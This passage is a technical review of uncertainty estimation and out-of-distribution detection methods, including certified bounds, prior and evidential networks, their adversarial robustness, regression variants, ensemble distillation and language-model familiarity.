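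The guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where CCU's error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for a plain network and 4.7% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, CCU's error was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the plain network and 24.7% for Outlier Exposure, so the paper's claim that CCU loses no accuracy is slightly overstated. CCU detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as Outlier Exposure. When the CIFAR-10 classifiers were tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 94.2% for CCU and 95.3% for Outlier Exposure.

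CCU's main weakness is that its densities are defined over pixels. A photograph of an unknown animal isn't far from the training photographs in pixel space, so CCU cannot guarantee low confidence on it.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, in a ReLU network, a specially designed extra class comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. An ordinary reject class gives no such guarantee, because its logit also grows linearly and can be smaller than another class's.

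### Certified bounds around outliers

Guarantees far from the data don't cover an unfamiliar photograph that someone has altered slightly to make it look familiar to the classifier. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addresses this case with a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). In one of its examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure is properly uncertain about a CIFAR-100 image of a chimpanzee, but an adversarial change of at most 0.01 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes it overconfident.

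GOOD computes an upper bound on the confidence over all such changes at once. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes bounds on the output of each unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, this gives an upper bound on how much any logit can exceed any other. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the top probability is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23%. The calculation lets $a$ and $b$ vary independently even if they depend on the same pixels, so the true maximum confidence can be much lower than the bound.

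The training loss keeps cross-entropy on labelled images. On outliers, it penalises the largest possible lead $D$ with the term $\log(D^2/2 + 1)$, which is zero only when the prediction is provably uniform across the whole range of changes.

The guarantee is specific to each image and radius: no change to the image within that radius can raise the confidence above the calculated bound. The bound may still be high for a new kind of image, so Bitterwolf and colleagues measured it on datasets that supplied no training outliers. The table gives three AUROCs for each network: on unaltered OOD images, on images altered by the strongest attack they found, and with every OOD image scored at its proven upper bound. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two. The percentage after GOOD is the share of outliers in each batch that get the full penalty; the rest are penalized only in their unaltered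 form.

| Known classes, OOD set and radius | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, under attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GOOD, 100% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | Plain | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
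| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | GOOD, 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | GOOD, 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

For house numbers, the guarantee is nearly perfect and does not reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the 80% version and stress that its guaranteed AUROC, 42.3%, is higher than what Outlier Exposure achieves under attack. It is still lower than the 50% guaranteed by a detector that gives every image the same score. Applying the penalty to every outlier raises the guarantee slightly above 50% but makes detection of unaltered images worse than with a plain network. Bitterwolf and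 colleagues blame the outliers, which came from 80 Million Tiny Images and still included some CIFAR-10 classes. If an outlier is a photograph of a cat, bounding the network's confidence around it also lowers confidence on the cats that the network should recognise.

The plain network's accuracy is modest. For comparison, Meinke and Hein's plain CIFAR-10 network, which has a different architecture, classified 94.4% of test images correctly. The radius of 0.01 is also small, at about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels.

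*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents ProoD, a later method that aims to remove this trade-off. The paper reports that ProoD has high accuracy, detects unaltered OOD images about as well as Outlier Exposure, and has a proven limit on its confidence around each OOD image.

### Teaching a prior network to distrust altered images

An attacker can also change a familiar image slightly so that the classifier predicts the wrong class. In their 2019 paper on the reverse KL loss, Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to resist such changes and to make them detectable. They replaced the outliers with altered copies of the training images. Both targets favour the correct class, but the target concentration $\beta$ is 100 for the original image and 1 for the altered copy. With ten classes, the targets are Dir(101,1,…,1) and Dir(2,1,…,1). The first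 gives the correct class a mean probability of 92%, while the second gives it 18% and every other class 9%. The predicted class is therefore the same, but the second distribution is very wide.

Ordinary adversarial training also uses altered images with their correct labels, but it doesn't train the network to be more uncertain about them. Malinin and Gales argue that the Dirichlet makes an attacker's task harder. The top probability depends only on the differences between logits, whereas mutual information also depends on their overall level, so an altered image has to reproduce both to escape detection.

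The method can reduce the precision for an original image if the altered version is too similar to it. Reverse KL averages the targets of inputs that the network can't distinguish, and Malinin and Gales gave altered images a weight of $\gamma = 30$. If the two versions were indistinguishable and equally common, the best concentration for the correct class would be about 5.2 for both, so the original would lose most of its precision.

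The networks were tested against attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector. An attack succeeds only if it changes the predicted class and escapes detection. At a strict threshold, few attacks succeed, but the detector rejects many unaltered images. The joint success rate is the share of attacks that succeed at the threshold where this share equals the share of unaltered images rejected. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every attack changes the class and the detector does no better than chance.

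On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate after 1,000 attack steps was 0.25 for the prior network, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary network, a network with standard adversarial training, and versions of both with Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-100, the prior network's advantage was smaller, though attacks on it still needed much more computation than attacks on the other models. Attacks that Malinin and Gales prepared on a separately trained copy of the prior network failed entirely on both datasets.

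A rate of 0.25 is a real improvement against attacks that could make large changes, up to 30 brightness levels per pixel. But the detector still rejects a quarter of unaltered images and misses a quarter of attacks. The result concerns the effort an attacker needs and doesn't show that undetectable images are rare. Attacks that tried to preserve the whole Dirichlet succeeded less often than attacks that considered only the class probabilities, which Malinin and Gales attribute to a harder optimisation problem, so a better search might succeed more often. Malinin and Gales left two other well-known families of attack for later work.

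### Dirichlet networks under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of Dirichlet network: a prior network with the reverse KL loss, an evidential network, a Posterior Network and a distilled ensemble. They first tested normally trained versions, so the prior network's training data included CIFAR-100 outliers but no altered images.

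The attacks on detection target the uncertainty estimate. The next table gives the AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN by differential entropy when only the SVHN images are altered. The radius is the total (Euclidean) size of the change. A change of radius 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-sized image with pixel values from 0 to 1, alters each value by less than 0.01.

| Network | Unaltered | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 4 |
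|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 54.4% | 40.7% | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| Evidential network | 80.3% | 58.2% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| Posterior Network | 81.8% | 60.5% | 23.3% | 18.1% |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8% | 72.0% | 20.8% | 15.4% |

The figure of 15.4% recurs because it is the lowest possible AUPR when 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are the positive class and 26,032 SVHN images are the negative class. Random guessing would give 28%. At the largest radius, the prior network and the distilled ensemble therefore ranked practically every altered SVHN image as more familiar than any CIFAR-10 image. Attacks that instead altered the CIFAR-10 images to look unfamiliar worked about as well.

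The networks also failed to detect attacks on the predicted class. With one altered copy per image, guessing would give an AUPR of 50%, and the lowest possible value is 31%. At a radius of 4, the four networks' AUPRs on CIFAR-10 were between 31% and 43%, so the altered images tended to be scored as more familiar than the originals. Larger changes were generally harder to detect on CIFAR-10, although they ought to be easier.

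These results are strong evidence against relying on a normally trained Dirichlet network when someone may be trying to fool it. They are weaker evidence about prior networks in particular, because the one that Kopetzki and colleagues trained was a poor detector even before any attack. Malinin and Gales reported an AUROC of 98.2% for theirs on the same pair of datasets.

Kopetzki and colleagues then added altered or noisy images to the training data. This made the predicted classes more robust but did not help any network detect attacks on those predictions. To measure the robustness of OOD detection without depending on a particular attack, they used randomised smoothing, which takes the detector's majority decision over many noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius within which that decision cannot change. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the normally trained prior network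 made correct, certified decisions on 83.2% of CIFAR-10 images, which it should accept, and 3.7% of SVHN images, which it should reject. After training with noisy images, the figures were 1.5% and 97.5%. They conclude that each network is robust either on familiar images or on unfamiliar ones. The extreme cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that noise moved nearly all the scores to one side of the threshold, making the detector robust only because it gave almost every image the same answer.

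This experiment doesn't directly contradict Malinin and Gales, who trained for a wide Dirichlet on altered images, but Kopetzki and colleagues disagree with that aim. They argue that a change too small to matter to a person should alter neither the class nor the uncertainty. Their ideal network would therefore give the same output for the altered image as for the original, which conflicts with training it to give a wider Dirichlet.

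Ordinary adversarial training may partly serve the second goal. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that entropy rises near the boundary between classes, so a network that keeps altered images away from the boundary also makes their uncertainty harder to raise. For evidential networks, however, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training is sensitive to the weight of the penalty on evidence for wrong classes and can become ineffective.

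### A stronger test in 2026

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training methods under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. It tests whether a CIFAR-10 classifier is uncertain enough about the inputs it gets wrong to reject them. The main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all rejection thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows results for unaltered and attacked images, averaged over four kinds of data augmentation.

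| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT classified more images correctly than standard adversarial training, but its uncertainty estimates were slightly less useful, even though fewer mistakes should by themselves lower the AUGRC. Robust predictions therefore do not guarantee robust uncertainty estimates. With one type of augmentation, the strongest existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the error rate among accepted predictions to at most 5%.

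EV-AT, Sournac and colleagues' own method, follows the aim that Kopetzki and colleagues preferred. It trains an evidential network on unaltered images and penalises any difference between the logarithms of the concentration parameters for an image and its altered copy. This keeps both the class probabilities and the precision steady. When Sournac and colleagues penalised only differences in the mean, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.6%. When they replaced the evidential loss with cross-entropy, it fell to 69.6%, so the Dirichlet seems to help here.

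The paper also reports that accuracy falls to 20.1% without the penalty on differences, and concludes that the evidential loss alone isn't robust. But this figure is the average for unaltered and attacked images, so accuracy on unaltered images was at most about 40%. The network had failed to learn the task, which makes the comparison nearly useless as evidence about attacks.

EV-AT detects mistakes using the entropy of the mean prediction rather than the spread of the Dirichlet. Sournac and colleagues tested it on unaltered, attacked and corrupted CIFAR images but not on unknown classes. They did not include prior networks in their tests, so Malinin and Gales' result on CIFAR-10 remains untested against this stronger set of attacks.

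## Regression, many classes and generated text

The losses in the earlier sections rely on a fixed list of classes. With ten classes, the least informative prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. The flat Dirichlet is the equivalent for distributions over class probabilities, and its entropies and divergences have exact formulas. A network that predicts a real number, such as a price or a distance, has no least informative prediction, because a uniform density over the whole number line would have to be zero everywhere and couldn't integrate to one. The normal distribution, the usual choice for such predictions, can be made wider without limit, and each tenfold increase in its standard deviation raises its differential entropy by 2.30 nats. Training the network to be uncertain on outliers therefore requires choosing how wide its prediction should be on them.

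### Grading spoken English

Malinin, Ragni and colleagues faced this choice in *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment* (2017), a year before the first prior network. Their network used 33 features of candidates' speech to grade them in a business English test. It output a normal distribution over grades, and a high variance meant that a human should grade the candidate instead.

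They first trained an ordinary network to output a mean and a variance. A second network started from the first one's weights and minimised

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(N_{\text{in}} \,\|\, p(y|x))\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(N_{\text{out}} \,\|\, p(y|x))\right].$$

The target $N_{\text{in}}$ is the first network's prediction. The target $N_{\text{out}}$ has the same mean, but its variance grows with the squared distance between the outlier and the average training candidate. The outliers came from factor analysis, which Malinin and Gales later used for digits.

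Training on outliers left the correlation with expert grades at 0.871. When expert grades replaced the tenth of machine grades with the highest variance, the correlation rose to 0.902, compared with 0.887 for the network trained without outliers and 0.897 for a Gaussian process, an older method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. These differences are small for a test set of 224 candidates, where a tenth is about 22 people. The experiment measured how well the variance identified wrong grades, which is not quite the same as identifying unfamiliar speakers.

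A single variance has the same limitation as the confidence loss. The model can give the same variance to a familiar kind of candidate whose grade is hard to predict and to a candidate whose accent was absent from training.

### A distribution over normal distributions

*Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) separated the two cases by having the network output a Normal-Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over the mean and inverse variance of a normal distribution. It plays the role that the Dirichlet plays for class probabilities. For a single target, the network outputs a predicted value, a noise estimate, and two strengths, $\kappa$ and $\nu$, which measure how much evidence supports the predicted value and the noise estimate, respectively.

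The loss is again a reverse KL divergence. For a labelled example, the target is a fixed prior updated as if the label had occurred $\beta$ times. For an outlier, the target is the prior alone. In classification that prior would be the flat Dirichlet, but a completely uninformative prior over normal distributions is improper (it doesn't integrate to one). Malinin and colleagues therefore centre the prior on the average training label and scale it to the spread of the labels.

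The prior still needs a strength, and they suggest a small value such as 0.01. For a single target, the resulting prediction is a bell curve with heavy tails, about ten times as wide as the spread of the training targets. A strength of 0.001 would make it about 32 times as wide, so in regression the prediction that represents knowing nothing depends on the chosen strength.

For an idealised network, averaging the targets as before gives

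$$\kappa(x) = \kappa_0 + \beta\, r(x),$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the prior's strength and $r(x)$ is again the probability that $x$ came from the labelled data and not from the outliers. So the advantage of training on outliers carries over, and so does the main criticism. Shen and colleagues show that the regression loss has the same form as the penalised losses for classification. Without outliers, $\kappa$ is about $\beta$ for every familiar input, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million.

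### Deep evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, wanted the same two kinds of uncertainty without outliers. Their network has four outputs: a predicted value $m$, the strength $\kappa$, and two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, that describe the noise variance. From these they calculate

$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{b}{a-1}, \qquad \text{variance of the mean} = \frac{b}{\kappa(a-1)}.$$

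The second quantity is meant to be high on unfamiliar inputs.

The penalty from evidential classification doesn't carry over. It pulls the output towards a distribution with no evidence, but the KL divergence from that distribution is undefined here. Giving the distribution a tiny amount of evidence makes the divergence finite, but the results then depend heavily on the amount. Amini and colleagues instead penalise evidence in proportion to the prediction error:

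$$L = -\log p(y \,|\, m, \kappa, a, b) + \lambda\, |y - m|\,(2\kappa + a).$$

On nine small benchmarks, their method matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on likelihood. Its prediction errors were similar overall, though sometimes larger. They also trained a network to estimate depth at every pixel in indoor photographs. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. It separated indoor scenes from outdoor driving scenes about as well as those methods did, but this is a fairly easy test.

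### The data don't separate noise from ignorance

Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the likelihood in this loss cannot determine all four outputs. Averaging over the unknown mean and variance gives a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. It has only three parameters: its centre $m$, its tail shape, which depends on $a$, and its squared width,

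$$w^2 = \frac{b\,(1+\kappa)}{a\,\kappa}.$$

Many combinations of $b$ and $\kappa$ give the same width and so fit the data equally well. In each row below, $a = 2$ and $w = 1$.

| $\kappa$ | $b$ | Noise variance | Variance of the mean | Penalty per unit of error and $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 202 |

The likelihood fixes the total variance at 2 but does not determine how much of it is noise. The penalty differs between the rows, but it is lowest for the first whenever there is any error, however noisy the data are. In theory, training should therefore push $\kappa$ to zero everywhere, and the network should attribute almost all the variance to model uncertainty. Good likelihoods on the benchmarks cannot show whether the network divides the variance correctly, because all three rows would score the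 same.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, asked why the method nevertheless gives plausible results. They repeated one of Amini and colleagues' experiments, in which a small network learns $y = x^3$ from 1,000 points between −4 and 4, with noise of standard deviation 3. The network's estimate of that standard deviation never rose above about 0.7, but the width of the t-distribution was close to 3, as the likelihood requires.

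The penalty lowers $\kappa$ faster where the error is larger, and the errors in the first few passes through the data mostly determined how low $\kappa$ went. The method's measure of ignorance therefore largely reflects how slowly the network learned each part of the curve. That can be a useful signal, since sparse or difficult regions often take longer to fit, but its numerical value means little. On the depth task, the supposed uncertainty about the mean was almost the same as the overall width of the t-distribution, and a network with ordinary normal outputs could learn that width too.

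Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic and concede that they cannot repair it. Meinert and Lavin had earlier proposed a constant ratio between $\kappa$ and the parameter that sets the tail shape. This removes the ambiguity, but the designer must then choose the overall balance between noise and ignorance by hand. Malinin and colleagues had also objected in 2020 that a network fitting its training data perfectly has no errors, so the penalty disappears and nothing prevents overconfidence.

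### Detecting unfamiliar scenes from depth estimates

Malinin and colleagues also compared the approaches on depth estimation. They trained networks on NYU, a set of indoor photographs, and on KITTI, a set of road scenes. When they trained a prior network on one dataset, they used the other as its outliers. They also trained an ensemble of five ordinary networks and distilled it into a single network with Normal-Wishart outputs. This distillation needs no outliers.

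The table gives AUROCs for two measures of spread: the variance of the mean and the expected KL divergence between two normal distributions drawn from the output.

| Training scenes | OOD scenes | Measure | Prior network | Evidential regression | Ensemble | Distilled ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | Bedrooms | Variance | 79.9% | 72.8% | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| Indoor | Bedrooms | KL divergence | 19.9% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 80.6% |
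| Indoor | Churches | Variance | 99.2% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Indoor | Churches | KL divergence | 0.3% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 95.2% |
| Roads | Bedrooms | Variance | 100.0% | 3.5% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Roads | Bedrooms | KL divergence | 100.0% | 0.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% |

The variance fails for most networks trained on roads because it depends on the scale of the prediction. The scenes in the cropped bedroom photographs look very close to the camera, so the networks predict short distances, with a small variance in metres. Multiplying every distance by ten would multiply the variance by 100 but leave the KL divergence unchanged. Class probabilities have no units, so this problem doesn't arise in classification.

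In the road-scene experiment, evidential regression failed to detect out-of-distribution inputs by both measures. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to its penalty, which reduces the evidence where absolute errors are large. Errors tend to be larger for distant objects, so the model assigns low uncertainty to nearby scenes even when they are unfamiliar.

The prior network's perfect scores on roads are less impressive than they look, because it was trained with indoor scenes as outliers and tested on bedrooms. When it was trained on indoor scenes instead, its two measures disagreed almost completely about churches. The network clearly responded differently to churches than to indoor scenes, but someone who had chosen KL divergence in advance would have accepted nearly all the churches as in-distribution. Malinin and colleagues found this network hard to train and saw a trade-off between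 accurate depths and good detection. They suggest that the two tasks interfere because estimating depth depends on local details, while recognising a dataset requires a view of the whole image. The distilled ensemble avoided this problem and was the most reliable detector using KL divergence.

### Why thousands of classes are hard

Classification with very many classes keeps the flat Dirichlet but runs into practical trouble. Evidential networks give every class a concentration of at least 1, which limits how confident they can be. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, derives the limit:

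$$\max_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} \le 1 - \frac{K-1}{\alpha_0}.$$

A top probability of 99% requires a precision of at least 900 with ten classes, 99,900 with 1,000 classes and about 4 million with 40,000. When there are more classes, the penalty on evidence for wrong classes also applies to more of them. This may be why *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, gives the penalty a weight of 1 for CIFAR-10 but 0.01 for ImageNet.

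In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) traced a different difficulty with ensemble distillation to the gradients. Suppose a new network starts with a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, and a member of the ensemble gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest equally among the other 999, at about one in ten million each.

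Under cross-entropy, the derivative is about −1 for the logit of the likely class and 0.001 for each of the others, so the other classes together balance the likely one. Under the Dirichlet likelihood, the derivative is −7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for every other class. The unlikely classes together contribute about 8,600, over a thousand times as much as the likely class. The likelihood depends on the logarithm of each probability, so training concentrates on whether a very unlikely class has a probability of one in a million or one in ten million.

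Ryabinin and colleagues first summarise the ensemble as a single Dirichlet, the proxy target. Its concentrations are

$$t_k = \bar\pi_k\, t_0 + 1, \qquad t_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_{k} \bar\pi_k \left(\ln \bar\pi_k - \overline{\ln \pi_k}\right)},$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the ensemble's average probability for class $k$ and $\overline{\ln \pi_k}$ is the average of its logarithm. The denominator measures disagreement, so the target is sharper when the networks agree.

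The new network then minimises the reverse KL divergence from this target, because the forward divergence has the same fault as the likelihood. In the example with 1,000 classes, if the target has the same probabilities and a precision of 100,000, the reverse divergence pulls on the likely class about 1.6 times as strongly as it pushes on all the others combined. Malinin and Gales had reversed the divergence for a different reason, to handle ambiguous labels.

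Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet into one network. Training with either of the two older losses never began to converge. With the proxy target, the distilled network classified 77.1% of test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary network and 79.0% for the ensemble.

The distilled network was less successful at detection. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from unknown classes, the spread of its Dirichlet gave an AUROC of 53.2%, compared with 62.7% for the ensemble and 62.9% for the proxy targets. A Dirichlet can therefore represent the ensemble's disagreement well enough, but the distilled network didn't learn to reproduce it on these images. The AUROCs above 80% in the same experiments were for altered or unusual images of known classes, such as drawings.

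### Spread matters more in translation

Ryabinin and colleagues also distilled ten English-to-German translation models. Each output token, a word or part of a word, comes from a vocabulary of 40,000. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing ordinary English sentences from four kinds of unusual input. The spread is the reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement between predictions.

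| Unusual input | Single model, entropy | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, spread | Distilled, entropy | Distilled, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with tokens in random order | 80.7% | 83.7% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 97.1% |
| Transcribed speech | 73.7% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| German sentences | 32.8% | 39.5% | 82.4% | 38.3% | 70.9% |
| French sentences | 27.1% | 25.0% | 73.6% | 15.9% | 60.1% |

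On photographs, measuring the spread usually added little beyond the entropy of the mean prediction, but in translation it made a large difference. Judged by entropy, the models were more certain about French input than about the English they had learned to translate, possibly because they copied much of the French. Ryabinin and colleagues suggest that a translation model can have high entropy even on familiar sentences because it chooses among a huge number of possible outputs. The Dirichlet was designed to separate out this kind of ambiguity, which is rare in ordinary image benchmarks.

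### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. But many tokens can continue a text correctly. A model with perfect knowledge of English should still spread its probability over many foods after "For lunch I had". A model that confidently continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" makes a low-entropy prediction that is wrong. In principle, a Dirichlet could be sharply peaked around a varied prediction in the first case and flat where the model lacks knowledge, but it is hard to find a training signal for its precision.

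*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) takes its evidence from the logits. It uses only the tokens with the largest logits because it treats the extremely low logits of most of the vocabulary as noise. However, as in an image classifier, cross-entropy does not determine the overall level of the logits, so the training objective provides no basis for interpreting that level as an amount of evidence.

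Other approaches add the evidential output later. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts already-trained models, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to large language models.

These methods suit multiple-choice questions much better than open-ended ones. If a model must answer A, B, C or D, there are four classes, and a flat Dirichlet has a clear meaning. McNamara pointed out that vacuity is still not comparable between questions with different numbers of options. Open-ended questions have no fixed set of classes. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing, so uncertainty between them is harmless. Semantic entropy therefore measures uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. Because of these differences, a good score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence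 that a method will detect ignorance in free text.

### Teaching a model how often it has seen a text

Wang tested directly whether a Dirichlet's precision can measure a model's experience with a text. The models were small transformers that predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* or *Emma*. At this scale, it is easy to count how often each string occurred in training.

As with repeated coin tosses, ordinary evidential losses give a network no reason to learn these counts. Wang therefore added a loss that sets the count as an explicit target for the precision:

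$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left[\log \alpha_0(x) - \log\big(c + n(x)\big)\right]^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $n(x)$ is the number of times the string $x$ occurred in training and $c$ is a small constant. A fifth of the distinct strings had no count targets, so Wang could test whether what the model learned from the other strings applied to them. On these strings from *Moby-Dick*, the rank correlation between precision and count, after adjusting for the model's confidence, was 0.17, compared with −0.01 for a standard evidential network.

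The precision also separated eight-character strings that never occurred in training from those that did, with an AUROC of 75.9%. Entropy was no better than guessing, at 49.3%, because how predictable the next character is depends little on whether the string is new.

Further tests suggest that the model had learned what common strings look like rather than which strings were in its training text. Wang added eight more copies of some passages to that text. For strings that had originally occurred once, the target precision more than doubled, but the model's precision rose by less than 2%. The model couldn't detect new strings at all (48.7%) when the strings were random and so had no typical form.

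The precision also predicted mistakes poorly. When Wang ranked predictions by certainty and averaged the error rate over all possible cut-offs, ranking by precision gave an average of 53%, and ranking by entropy gave 31%. Many errors occurred on familiar but ambiguous strings, and many new strings were easy to continue. These models are tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about large language models, but the argument about the loss applies at any size.

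### What "out-of-distribution" means for a model trained on the web

A shoe is clearly out-of-distribution for a classifier of handwritten digits, but the term is much less clear for a model trained on a large part of the web. Almost any text is out-of-distribution if the term means that the exact text never occurred in training. Even in Wang's experiment, 96.9% of the 16-character strings in the test chapters of *Moby-Dick* were new.

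A more useful reading is that the kind of text was rare, as with an uncommon language or scrambled words. The translation experiments tested this kind of shift. But an unusual text, such as a familiar story with odd spelling, can still be easy to understand.

The reverse case is probably more important to users. A question about an obscure person, or about an event after the training data ended, may consist entirely of common words in a common order, so the input looks familiar even though the model lacks the fact needed to answer it. Wang cites earlier findings that large models answer less reliably about rare entities, and notes that researchers can now count exact strings in collections of trillions of tokens. These counts could serve as a training target for familiarity, though a name can appear often in the data without the needed fact.

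If a developer fine-tunes a language model for a narrow task, such as sorting bank customers' questions, the original definition applies again. The labelled questions are the in-distribution data, and other requests can serve as outliers. Outliers are hard to choose for a general assistant, because text collected from the web may already be in the training data, and an unusual request is often one the assistant should try to answer.
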